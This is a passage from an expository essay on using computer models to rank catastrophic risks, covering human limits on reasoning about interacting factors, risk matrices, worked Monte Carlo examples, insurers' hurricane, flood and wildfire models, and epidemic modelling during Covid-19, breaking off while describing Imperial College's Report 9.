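# Computer Models as Aids to Ranking Catastrophic Risks: Where They Help, Where They Fail and What People Must Check

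## Why people use models to rank risks

Risk prioritisation means deciding which risks get attention or money first, based on how likely they are, how much harm they would do and what anyone can do about them. A government does it when it divides a budget between flood walls and vaccine stocks, and an insurer does it when it decides how much capital to hold against hurricanes. The policy tool called comparative risk analysis dates from 1987, when the US Environmental Protection Agency published *Unfinished Business*, a comparison of environmental problems, according to Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*. Such comparisons help officials decide where to focus their efforts to reduce risk. Many people who do this work now rely on risk models, which are computer programs that turn stated assumptions and data about hazards into estimates of likelihood or harm.

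The simplest way to rank risks is to multiply the likelihood of each by the harm it would do. This gives the expected loss, which is the average loss over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A town with a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing 10 million dollars has an expected loss of 100,000 dollars a year. A town that loses 100,000 dollars every year has the same expected loss. Hardly anyone would treat the two alike, because only the first town can go bankrupt from a single loss.

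People also measure harm in more than one unit. A ranking framework that the US National Academies describe includes fairness, scientific understanding and uncertainty as well as illness and death, because research shows that all of these matter to people when they evaluate a risk. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) point out in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that anyone who ranks hazards must first group them into a manageable number of categories, and that this grouping involves value choices that can affect the result. For example, air pollution may well rank near the top if an agency lists it as one item, but car exhaust, power stations and wood stoves may not if the agency lists them separately.

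Risks also share causes. An earthquake that cuts a hospital's power may also block the road used to deliver fuel for its backup generator. An analyst who rates the two failures separately will greatly underestimate the chance of both happening together.

Officials also use rankings to decide how to spend a budget. A large risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a medium one with a cheap remedy, so officials often need to compare the remedies. A common method is to score the remedies and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that this method fails to get the most risk reduction when the benefits of different remedies are uncertain and correlated, which it says they often are. Suppose that two coastal defences would each save 100 lives if the next big storm comes from the south and none if it comes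 from the north, with even odds, and that an unrelated measure has an even chance of saving 90. The two defences rank highest, at 50 expected lives each, but an agency that buys both has a one in two chance of saving nobody. If it buys one defence and the unrelated measure, the expected number of lives saved drops only from 100 to 95, and the chance of saving nobody falls to one in four. The list misses this because it ranks each remedy without regard to what else the agency buys. The paper recommends choosing the whole set together, using the methods that investors use to choose a portfolio.

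### How many factors people can hold together

All of this requires a person to keep several things in mind at once, which is hard when they interact, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) give the example of choosing a restaurant. The money a diner has affects the choice, and so does the importance of the occasion, though the occasion may count for more when money is plentiful. Hunger might make the diner extravagant, but only if he is not really poor. The choice now depends on three factors, and nobody can state the effect of any one without mentioning the other two. The three psychologists proposed that human thought is limited by the number of related variables it must process in parallel, and they put a soft limit at four, counting the choice of restaurant as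 one of the variables.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this idea with bar graphs in *How many variables can humans process?* They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading this type of data. Each problem paired a graph of invented figures on an everyday topic with an incomplete verbal description, which the participant had to complete to match the bars. In a two-way interaction, for example, people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way problem, the size of that difference depends on whether the cake is iced or plain, and in a four-way problem, all of this depends on whether the cake is rich or low in fat. Every factor had two levels. The experimenters also compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had about the same number of bars and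 words, so that the harder item was not simply the longer one.

The participants were significantly slower and less accurate on the four-way problems than on the three-way ones, and on five-way problems they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news release about the experiment, quotes one participant as saying, "I kept losing information."

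Thirty people solving one kind of puzzle are weak evidence for a general law, but part of the result has held up. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave the cake problems to 86 students, with two problems at each level. Sixty-three students got both paired three-way problems right and 50 got both four-way problems right, and the four-way problems took about a quarter longer. The students knew little about interactions beforehand and had seen only one worked example and one practice item at each level. More than half still got both four-way problems right, which suggests a gradual decline more than a sharp limit. Du and Sun did not test five-way problems, which produced the more striking half of the original finding.

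The experiment measures only how many relations a person can hold in mind together, and people have ways around that limit. Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe two. In segmentation, a person breaks the task into steps and does them one at a time. In chunking, a person combines several items into one, as when a baker treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single instruction. The experimenters chose statistical interactions because neither method helps much with them. Paper and spreadsheets also help people work around the limit, since they store the parts while someone works through them. A committee with a whiteboard can therefore deal with a problem of five or fifteen factors, although probably no one in the room ever sees how all of them affect one another.

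The number of items people can hold in memory is a separate question from the number of relations they can process, though the two numbers are close. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews memory experiments in which people who could not rehearse silently recalled about three chunks, whatever the size of the chunk. Researchers still debate how to define and measure this capacity, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, and "about four" is best taken as a rule of thumb.

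### What the shortcuts lose

Chunking combines several variables into one, which can hide how they relate to each other. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A dial reduces these three quantities to one reading, which is all a driver needs, but nobody can work out from that reading alone how speed would change if the same journey took twice as long. Halford raised a related worry in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), that a worker who faces too many variables may fall back on a simplified version of the task, leave something out and decide wrongly.

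Organisations that rank risks have a standard simplified version of their own. They rate each risk high, medium or low on a few scales, often in a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, shows how such labels can reverse an order, with an example that he takes from earlier work by Cox and two co-authors. An analyst scores two germs that terrorists might use from 1 to 6 on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, 3 and 4 as medium, 5 and 6 as high. Germ A scores 3, 3 and 6, which reads medium, medium, high. Germ B scores 4, 4 and 4, or medium throughout, so A looks worse. If the three properties add up to the danger, however, the germs tie at 12. If they multiply, which is the more natural assumption when a germ must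 be obtained and must spread before it can kill, then B is worse, at 64 against 54. (Rozell prints 36 for the second product, a slip that leaves the order as it was.)

The problem gets worse when the least likely events do the most harm, as is common with terrorism. Rozell, drawing on Cox, says that a risk matrix can then reverse the true order of the risks and do worse than choosing at random. This result is mathematical, and it is less clear how often such reversals happen in practice. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether the matrices improve decisions, although national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt them. For an analyst short of time, Rozell suggests either a very simple quantitative model or expert judgement, which is at least openly subjective.

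### How fast the combinations grow

Analysts still have to combine the figures, and the possible combinations multiply quickly as factors are added. Ten factors that are each either true or false, such as whether the levee is sound, the pumps work or the warning goes out in time, can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. They form 45 pairs in which one factor might change the effect of the other, and 120 triples. An analyst who spent one minute on each combination would need about 17 hours. Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, which would take about two years of nonstop work at the same pace. A computer can run through either set in moments.

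However fast the program runs, people must supply every parameter, meaning each number the model needs as input, such as the yearly chance that a pump fails. A model in which each of the 1,024 combinations had its own level of risk would need 1,024 parameters, and for rare catastrophes nobody has the data. Modellers therefore leave out most interactions. If each factor adds its own effect to a baseline, 11 parameters are enough; if every pair may interact as well, the model needs 56. The program then combines the parameters without the errors people make when they tire or lose track. But people chose which interactions to leave out before the program ran, and the output will not show whether they left out the wrong one.

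The common kinds of model differ largely in how they limit the number of interactions between factors that people must consider. With a weighted index, the analyst scores a set of indicators, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so the index includes no interactions unless someone adds them. With a fault tree, engineers start from an accident and trace back the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. A simulation contains rules for how a storm moves or an infection spreads, and the computer uses them to generate many possible histories. With a fitted statistical model, the analyst chooses the form of an equation and the computer finds the parameters that best match past records, so this method requires such records. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, and the analyst supplies probabilities for each factor given only the factors whose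 arrows lead to it. A language model differs in kind from these because it is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. It will give a probability or a ranking in answer to a question in ordinary words, without anyone having written down the assumptions behind the answer.

### Two risks, ranked by simulation

An invented example with two risks shows what a model can add to a list. An analyst's median estimate of the yearly loss from risk A is $100 million, meaning she thinks the true loss is as likely to be above that figure as below it. She is 90% sure that the loss is between $10 million and $1 billion. For risk B, her median is $50 million and her 90% range is $25 million to $100 million. She treats both losses as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Losses then cannot fall below zero, and they extend much further above the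 median than below it.

Each range fixes the spread, σ, of its curve. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above its midpoint, so σ is ln(1,000/100)/1.645, or about 1.40, for A and ln(100/50)/1.645, or about 0.42, for B.

Monte Carlo simulation means running a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. In this case, each run uses two random numbers from a standard bell curve, one for A and one for B. To get the loss for A, the computer multiplies the first number by 1.40, takes the exponential and multiplies the result by 100. It does the same for B with the second number, using 0.42 and 50. If the two random numbers are −0.5 and 0.3, the loss is about 50 for A and 57 for B, so B is larger in that run. Over many thousands of runs, A is larger about 68% of the time, and the average loss is about 266 for A and about 55 for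 B.

A's mean loss is 266, although its median is only 100. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), so a wider range raises the mean even when the median doesn't change. The worst 5% of draws account for about 40% of A's expected loss. The expected loss, which is the figure that matters most to a budget, therefore depends heavily on the part of the range the analyst probably knows least about.

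So far the errors in the two estimates have been independent. In practice both may rest on the same forecast of building costs, and if that forecast is too low, both losses are too low. Suppose that the errors, in logarithms, have a correlation of 0.8. A is then larger in about 74% of draws. With two risks a formula gives the same answer as the simulation:

share of draws in which A is larger = Φ( ln(100/50) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

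Here ρ is the correlation and Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The correlation reduces the square root from about 1.46 to about 1.09, because an error common to both estimates partly cancels when someone compares them. But for anyone who bears the losses from both risks, the correlation makes very high totals more likely, since the two losses tend to be high together. With hundreds of inputs there is usually no such formula, and the analyst has to simulate.

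Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see which ones alter the result or the ranking. The last two rows below show the results of two more changes to the analyst's estimates for A, each with independent errors.

| Estimates | Draws in which A is larger | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 68% | 266 | 55 |
| Errors correlated at 0.8 | 74% | 266 | 55 |
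| A's range narrowed to 25–400 | 77% | 143 | 55 |
| A's median 40, range 4–400 | 44% | 107 | 55 |

Narrowing A's range makes A the larger risk more often but nearly halves its expected loss. In the last row, B is larger in most draws, but A has about twice the expected loss. Which one is "the bigger risk" then depends on whether people care about the typical case or the average, a choice that computing can't settle.

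Someone who sees only the list "1. A, 2. B" cannot tell that the order has roughly one chance in three of being wrong, or that A's expected loss is nearly five times B's. The order also doesn't show where the money should go. If the same sum would cut A's losses by 10% or B's by 80%, spending it on B would avert about $44 million a year, compared with about $27 million for A.

### What is left for people

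This arithmetic does not test whether 10 to 1,000 was a sensible range. The analyst needs validation for that, which means comparing a model's estimates with outcomes that were not used to build it. An insurer with hundreds of such ranges can count how many outcomes fall outside them. If the share is far above one in ten, the ranges are too narrow. An analyst with a single range for an event that has never happened cannot do this. She still faces model uncertainty, the chance that the model itself is wrong, which the model's ranges do not include.

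Another difficulty is that human opponents, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a published ranking by targeting the city with the weakest defences. Rozell mentions critics who object to probability models of terrorism because the models cannot account for what terrorists know about the assessments.

Risk models are therefore useful for combining factors, which people do badly when there are more than about four. People still have to choose the model's inputs, define what counts as harm and decide when to disbelieve the result. That last decision is the hardest to make well without outcome feedback, meaning events that show whether earlier estimates were right, soon and often enough for people to learn from them. Insurers get some of this feedback every storm season, but people who estimate the chance of nuclear war get almost none.

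## Insurance models of hurricanes, floods and wildfires

Insurers call their risk models for hurricanes, floods, wildfires and earthquakes catastrophe models. They use these models to set prices, limit how much they insure in one area, and decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. All of these decisions involve ranking risks, such as wind in Florida against fire in California.

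### From a simulated storm to an insurer's bill

The modeller starts with an event set, a long list of simulated storms, fires or floods. Historical records are too short to use alone, because many stretches of coast have no severe hurricane on record. So modellers estimate how often storms form, where they travel and how strong they get, and use a computer to generate new storms from those estimates. The Moody's model of US wildfires has more than 60 million events in 100,000 simulated years. Each simulated year is a possible version of the same year.

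For each event, the program then works out the hazard at every insured address, such as the wind speed or the depth of water. A damage function converts the hazard into the share of the building's value that is lost, which depends on the building's construction. Light metal structures are more than three times as vulnerable to hurricane-force winds as reinforced concrete ones, according to AIR Worldwide (2005), a modelling firm now part of the data company Verisk.

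The next step uses the insured values. In an example from AIR Worldwide (2009), a storm does 30% damage to a building that would cost $225,000 to replace, a loss of $67,500. Builders charge more after a disaster, when many people need them at once, and modellers allow for this "demand surge". Milliman's *Industry insured losses for Los Angeles wildfires* added 15%, which the actuarial firm describes as customary. The same increase would bring the loss in the AIR example to $77,625. The last step applies the financial terms of the policy. If the owner has agreed to pay the first $5,000, the insurer owes $72,625.

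An underwriter, the person who decides which properties to insure and at what price, could do most of this for one house. It is harder to add up losses that strike thousands of houses together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $70,000 loss. The average loss is $700,000 a year whatever the cause. If the cause is kitchen fires, which strike houses separately, about ten houses burn in a typical year, and more than 20 burn in fewer than one year in 500. If the cause is a storm that damages all 1,000 houses at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $70 million in the other, on average. An underwriter who looks at the houses one at a time will not see this difference.

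Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for AIR, describe how insurers once used pins on a map to mark the properties they insured, so that one fire could not destroy too many of them. Insurers extended the practice to windstorms in the 1930s but had largely dropped it by the 1960s and 1970s, because it was slow and no major catastrophe had occurred. A catastrophe model shows which insured properties each storm in its event set could hit, and also assigns each storm a probability and a cost.

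### Hurricane Andrew

Few insurers used such models before 1992. Karen Clark had founded AIR five years earlier, and its event set already contained Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion, according to Churney and Ma. Until Hurricane Hugo in 1989, no disaster in the world had cost insurers more than $1 billion. Clark told Business Insurance that people thought the worst case was about $7 billion.

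Part of the reason was that insurers did not track the locations and values of the properties they insured, according to Insurance Post's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*. They estimated possible hurricane losses from their premiums, which had grown more slowly than the property at risk. Florida's population had doubled between 1970 and 1990, during a lull in hurricanes.

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Within hours AIR estimated the insured loss at about $13 billion. (Churney and Ma give this as an upper figure, but Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that AIR thought losses could exceed it.) An AIR executive recalled in Business Insurance (2012) that clients' reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage". The industry's own early projections were in the mid-single-digit billions. The final insured loss was $15.5 billion, so AIR's estimate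 was about 16% too low and the industry's projections were less than half the actual figure. At least 11 insurers became insolvent.

AIR already knew where the storm had landed and how strong it was when it made its estimate, so the result supports its figures for damage and property values but is only weak evidence about how often such storms occur. Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was "not the 'Big One'" and found it disturbing that people treated it as a freak. A single storm could not prove her right about frequency, but it did prove that $7 billion was not the worst case, and insurers began to buy models. Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) reported that a new group of reinsurers in Bermuda had adopted models to price disaster risks that the industry had previously judged mostly by rules of thumb.

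Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* credits models with the industry's better record since Hurricane Andrew, noting that insured losses of $110 billion in 2011 bankrupted no company. Models probably helped, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of other differences. The 2011 losses were spread across Japan, New Zealand, Thailand and the United States, and after Andrew insurers had also raised prices and deductibles, while Florida had set up a state reinsurance fund.

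### The measure decides the ranking

A catastrophe model produces a range of possible yearly losses, each with a probability, and an insurer has to reduce that range to one number before it can rank risks. That number can be the expected loss, which insurers call the average annual loss, or the loss at a given return period. The 1-in-200-year loss, for example, is the loss an insurer has a 0.5% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. To find it from 100,000 simulated years, an analyst sorts the years from largest loss to smallest and takes the loss in the 500th.

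Suppose peril A costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of happening each year, while peril B costs $1 billion and has a 0.4% chance.

| Measure | Peril A | Peril B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $5 million | $4 million | A |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $10 million | $0 | A |
| 1-in-500-year loss | $10 million | $1 billion | B |
| Average of the worst 1 in 200 years | $10 million | $800 million | B |

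B doesn't appear in the 1-in-200-year loss because that figure is the loss in the 500th worst of the 100,000 simulated years, and B strikes in only about 400. An insurer that covered both perils and held just enough money for its 1-in-200-year loss would have $10 million to cover losses that could reach $1.01 billion. The measure in the last row avoids this problem by averaging the losses in all 500 worst years, including those when B strikes.

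The ranking is also very sensitive to B's probability. If the chance were 0.6% instead of 0.4%, B's average loss would be $6 million and its 1-in-200-year loss would rise from zero to $1 billion, so B would rank first in every row. An insurer's experience would be little help in choosing between the two figures, because the chance of not seeing B in 25 years is about 90% if the probability is 0.4% and about 86% if it is 0.6%.

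The same choice arises with real perils. Verisk's *Europe's Insured Losses Are Climbing as Catastrophes, Inflation and Construction Costs Combine* (2026) puts the world's average annual insured loss from catastrophes at $171 billion, the 1-in-100-year loss at $477 billion and the 1-in-250-year loss at $606 billion. Severe thunderstorms make up 40% of the average, and tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, make up 27%. Thunderstorms, a little like A, do frequent damage across many places. Insurance Business' *Catastrophe models have become the starting point, not the answer* (2026) estimates that a single hurricane over a major city might cost $150 billion, so hurricanes could well come first in a ranking by rare losses.

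### Katrina and the levees

When Hurricane Katrina hit Louisiana and Mississippi on 29 August 2005, many insurers relied on the "probable maximum loss", usually the loss at one chosen return period. In Carrier Management (2015), Clark wrote that they relied too heavily on this figure and so missed concentrations of property in areas that did not determine it. If a company's probable maximum loss came from a storm in Florida, for example, the company could sell many more policies in New Orleans with little change in the figure.

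The modelling firms' first estimates were also too low. The first three rows below come from PropertyCasualty360's *Guy Carpenter summarizes Hurricane Katrina* (2005), the two later estimates by Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now Moody's RMS, from Insurance Journal (2005), and the actual figure from PropertyCasualty360's *5 major changes in P&C insurance since Hurricane Katrina* (2015).

| Katrina's insured loss | Billions of dollars |
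|---|---|
| AIR, first estimate | 12–26 |
| Eqecat, first estimate | 9–16 |
| RMS, first estimate | 10–25 |
| RMS, 2 September, without the New Orleans flood | 20–35 |
| RMS, 9 September, with the flood | 40–60 |
| Actual insured property damage | more than 41 |

All three initial ranges missed the outcome, and RMS's range included it only after the firm added the flood. In *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers*, Naik (2025) blames models that overestimated the strength of the levees and did not fully account for storm surge, the sea water that a hurricane pushes ashore. In *20 years after Hurricane Katrina, are insurers ready*, Boyd and Bannister (2025) write that insurers had not modelled the levee breaches at all. The two accounts are compatible, since a model that leaves out breaches in effect assumes that the levees will always hold.

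AIR's model included storm surge but left out inland flooding because most insurers did not cover it, an AIR vice president told Insurance Journal (2005). After the levees broke, it was no longer clear what insurers covered. PropertyCasualty360's *Katrina Loss Pegged At $34.4 Billion* (2005) reports that Mississippi's attorney general and private owners went to court over the flood exclusions, and that AIR put all the water damage at $44 billion. AIR Worldwide (2006) assumed that private insurers would pay for 10% of the flood and surge damage, or about $4.4 billion on that total. RMS expected $15–25 billion of insured losses from the New Orleans flood alone. The two firms may not have counted the same policies, but much of the difference probably came from the legal question of what insurers had to cover, which a flood model cannot answer.

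The models also left out an interaction between damage and evacuation. In *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats*, a presentation for RMS, Ellingson (2007) describes roofs and air-conditioning ducts that the wind had torn open. Rain came in, and nobody dealt with the water for two weeks in the summer heat because the residents had left the city. The cost of roof damage therefore depended on whether the owner could go home. Modellers now adjust for such costs, but Boyd and Bannister call the adjustments "relatively unsophisticated".

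AIR defended its model in 2006 by pointing out that it had contained losses as large as Katrina's before the storm, which answers the charge that such a total was unthinkable. But the total would not have helped an insurer with too many policies in New Orleans, who needed to know where the loss would fall and why. Other modellers had foreseen the flood itself. In Hurricane Pam, a government simulation exercise held before Katrina, water poured over the levees and flooded much of the city.

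Many models now include the chance that New Orleans's levees fail, but not the chance that other, smaller defences do, according to Boyd and Bannister. AIR modelled Hurricane Katrina again, once with the city's defences failing and once with them holding. Louisiana's insured losses were 29% lower when the defences held, Canadian Underwriter reported, although wind was the main cause of insured losses in both cases. In 2024 Hurricane Helene brought extreme flooding and landslides to inland places such as Asheville, North Carolina. In a report quoted by Naik, the insurance broker Jencap said that traditional models had concentrated on the coast and underestimated the potential for severe inland flooding.

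### House-to-house fire in Los Angeles

The Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025 destroyed more than 18,000 structures around Los Angeles. A year later, insurers had paid about $22.4 billion and expected to pay around $40 billion in total, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Lessons From LA Wildfires, One Year On*. New Telegraph's *Insured Catastrophe Losses Dropped By $40bn In 2025* puts insurers' losses from the 2018 Camp Fire, previously the most expensive California wildfire, at $12.5 billion.

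Insurance Insider ILS's *Vendor models were seriously underestimating California wildfire risk* collected estimates of the return period of a $40 billion wildfire in California. Estimates from commercial models were generally between 100 and 200 years. Verisk's was 150 years, after a 2024 update reduced it from several hundred. Karen Clark & Company said its own estimate was under 100 years. Managers of funds that invest in insurance risk gave estimates of about 50 years, and one of them gave 30.

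The fires are some evidence for the fund managers' view, but not much. A fire this large is three times as likely in a given year if the true rate is 1 in 50 as it is if the rate is 1 in 150. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is about 18% at the higher rate and 6% at the lower, so the event would not be astonishing at either rate. The publication also gathered these opinions after the fires, when a short return period was easier to believe.

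Bannister (2025), in *The Los Angeles fires*, writes that many wildfire models underrepresent the point at which a wildfire becomes an urban fire. Once embers ignite a few houses, the fire can feed on fences, decking and cars and spread from one building to the next, even across roads. A model based on vegetation will therefore underestimate the danger to streets with little of it. In Los Angeles, the safeguards also failed together. The strong winds that drove the fire grounded the firefighting aircraft, while hydrants ran dry and abandoned cars blocked the evacuation routes.

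Some modellers had already included urban fire spread. RMS's latest wildfire model has a component for it, and Cosgrove writes in *2025 Catastrophe Review* that the firm's surveys after the fires validated its assumptions. This is the company's assessment of its own model, and it concerns how fire spreads more than how often a fire of this size will happen.

The cost of replacing the houses also mattered. Verisk's *The LA fires changed the wildfire claims landscape* puts the average replacement cost of a single-family home at $170,000 for the Camp Fire, $598,000 for the Eaton Fire and $1.18 million for the Palisades Fire. A model fitted to losses from earlier fires could have predicted the number of burnt houses correctly and still got the total loss badly wrong. Verisk's own estimates for the two Los Angeles fires total $28–35 billion, somewhat below the roughly $40 billion that insurers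 expect.

### The modellers' reply

Saleh, writing for the modelling firm Moody's in *Unearthing uncertainty*, argues that much of what people call a "model miss" comes from the way insurers use models. He gives the example of insurers who update property values in line with consumer prices when construction costs have risen faster.

AIR had made a similar case two months after Katrina. It examined data from companies representing more than half of the US property market and found that nine out of ten commercial properties were listed with replacement values well below its specialists' estimates. Insurers' average values ranged from 20% to 80% of the figure from a standard engineering calculation. If a company enters half the true value of its buildings, the model will report about half the true damage. AIR also found that some policies covering many buildings listed only one address, often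 the headquarters, so a simulated storm could miss buildings that a real one would hit.

AIR sold property valuations as well as models, which gave it an interest in this conclusion. But reinsurers had noticed the problem too. Andrew Castaldi of the reinsurer Swiss Re told Insurance Journal in 2005 that local insurers were often "off by a factor of two or three", typically because of poor data or factors that the models left out. Twenty years later Clark told Naik that commercial property data was still astonishingly poor, and suggested this was because higher values mean higher modelled losses and probably higher premiums.

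Saleh also complains that some users run too few simulations. In 10,000 simulated years, only about 20 have losses at or above the 1-in-500-year level, and chance alone will often move that count by four or five. In 100,000 years there are about 200, and the typical error in the count falls from roughly 22% to 7%. He adds that better property data may barely change an insurer's average loss while moving losses from some locations to others, which may greatly change the ranking of individual properties.

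The reply is convincing about undervalued buildings, but it does not cover the levees. Even with perfect data on every house in New Orleans, a model that left out levee failures could not have simulated one. Saleh acknowledges that models have changed as events revealed new causes of loss, and he considers it unrealistic to expect modellers to foresee them all. An insurer who accepts this still has to decide how much extra money to hold for causes not yet modelled.

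### Storms made by generative AI

In 2026 modellers were using generative AI to produce larger event sets. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, which draws on a *Financial Times* report, describes the method of Fathom, a flood-modelling firm that Swiss Re owns. Conventional climate models solve physical equations for every cell of a grid, which takes a great deal of computing. Fathom instead used about 1,000 years of existing climate simulations to train a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The program then produced tens of thousands of years of weather for the climate projected for 2030. A second program sharpened the results from squares 100 kilometres wide to squares 10 kilometres wide, which is fine enough to capture patterns of rainfall. Modellers at Verisk now use generative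 AI to simulate extreme wind and rain together instead of one after the other.

Such a program can also produce storms that look plausible but break the laws of physics. "You can hallucinate some absolute slop using these techniques," says Oliver Wing, Fathom's scientific director. Modellers can screen out some of these storms by checking them against physical laws. It is harder to detect when physically possible storms occur too often or too rarely. The extra years reduce the sampling noise that Saleh describes and supply new combinations of wind and rain. They probably add little knowledge about how common the worst storms are, because the program learned this from the original 1,000 simulated years.

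Buyers may also resist better science. One modeller told the *Financial Times* that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", meaning the one with the lower loss estimate. This is a single unnamed source who works for the sellers, and insurers have a good reason to want accurate estimates, since they pay the claims. But that reason is weakest for rare events. An insurer that picked the model with the lower chance for peril B would most likely see no B for 25 years, and could meanwhile charge less than its more cautious competitors.

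### Who checks the models

Florida has reviewed hurricane models since 1995. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) has 12 members, including actuaries, a meteorologist, a statistician, a structural engineer and the state's insurance consumer advocate. It last revised its standards in October 2025. Its principles forbid models biased in either direction, which directly addresses the worry about low estimates. Modelling firms must give members enough information to judge a model, including trade secrets. The members discuss those secrets in closed meetings but vote in public.

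The commission also sends experts to question the modellers. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) describes their three-day review of the state's public model in May 2025. Intelligent Insurer's *Florida okays all six bidders in hurricane model review* (2025) reports that the state approved all six submitted models in June. This may mean that the bar is low, or that firms correct their faults during the review. The commission's experts recorded that updates to one firm's model, Impact Forecasting's, had raised its average statewide loss by 20.1%. The commission had also accepted the firm's model under its previous standards, so the average losses from two approved versions of one model can differ by a fifth. Since 2023 Florida has allowed insurers to average two or more approved models, Insurance Journal reports, partly because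 some in the industry feared that a single model could skew the rates insurers requested.

California's insurance department has reviewed Moody's wildfire model for use in setting rates. Florida's commission reviews models for residential insurance, but not for the commercial properties whose recorded values Clark was still criticizing in 2025. Academics could check more of this work, but *Understanding Research Priorities in Natural Catastrophe Insurance* (Lamb, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicts over intellectual property, funding and incentives among the obstacles to working with the industry. Insurers do some checking themselves. Richard Dixon of the insurer OAK Global told Insurance Business that his company treats a model's output as a starting point and adjusts it using its own research. He also warned that fitting a model too closely to past losses makes it worse at estimating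 losses from events that have not happened yet.

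## Epidemic models during Covid-19

Forecasters who estimated the next month's Covid-19 deaths learned the answer a month later, while an insurer may wait decades to learn whether it judged the risk of a rare hurricane correctly. Before the pandemic, officials had to rank diseases by how much they deserved preparation, and once it began they had to rank measures by how many deaths each would prevent.

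### How an epidemic model works

The basic model divides a population of N people into three groups. Susceptible people (S) can still catch the disease, infected people (I) can pass it on, and recovered people (R) can do neither. Three equations give the rate at which each group grows or shrinks:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people each case infects at the start of the epidemic.

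Suppose that 100 people in a city of one million have the disease, that β is 0.24 and that γ is 0.1, so an infection lasts ten days on average. R₀ is then 2.4. On the first day the 100 people infect 24 others and 10 recover, which leaves 114. At first the number rises by about 14% a day and doubles every 5.3 days. A program that repeats this sum once a day gives these results:

| Day | People infected at that time |
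|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 370 |
| 20 | 1,370 |
| 30 | 5,030 |
| 40 | 18,000 |
| 50 | 59,000 |
| 60 | 149,000 |
| 72 (peak) | 225,000 |

The number grows 180-fold in 40 days although nobody behaves differently. Growth slows later only because infected people meet fewer susceptible ones. By the end, about 88% of the city has caught the disease.

If people cut their contacts by a third from the start, β falls to 0.16 and the number infected grows by 6% a day. On day 40, about 1,000 people have the disease instead of 18,000. If people cut their contacts by 60%, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic shrinks from the first day.

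### Why people underestimate the growth

Someone who saw only the first two rows of the table might expect another 270 infections every ten days, which would mean about 1,200 by day 40. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias. It differs from the limit of about four interacting variables because people make it even when they have only one quantity to follow.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments, run in the United States in mid-March 2020, which found that people saw the spread of the coronavirus as largely linear. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, participants learned the number of infected people and the doubling time, then estimated how the number had changed in the days before and how it would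 change over the next 15. Participants who got help working through the growth step by step made smaller errors and supported social distancing more than the others.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. In an experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the participants who estimated case numbers expected other people to guess too low, but as a group they guessed too low themselves. They also drastically underestimated the benefit of slowing the growth. They did better when the experimenters described the growth as a doubling time instead of a daily percentage. Even people with an advanced education in mathematics make the mistake, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of this research. Pencil-and-paper arithmetic is enough to correct it, so this part of the case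 for models doesn't depend on sophisticated ones.

### Imperial College's Report 9

A much more detailed model helped to persuade the British government to order a lockdown. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published by a team at Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, compared measures for slowing the virus in Great Britain and the United States. The team adapted a simulation it had built for influenza. It contained a made-up population with the real pattern of commuting distances, households, schools and workplaces, and the virus spread through contacts in these places. The team set R₀ at 2.4 and assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, ranging from 0.002% of children under ten to 9.3% of people aged 80 or over.

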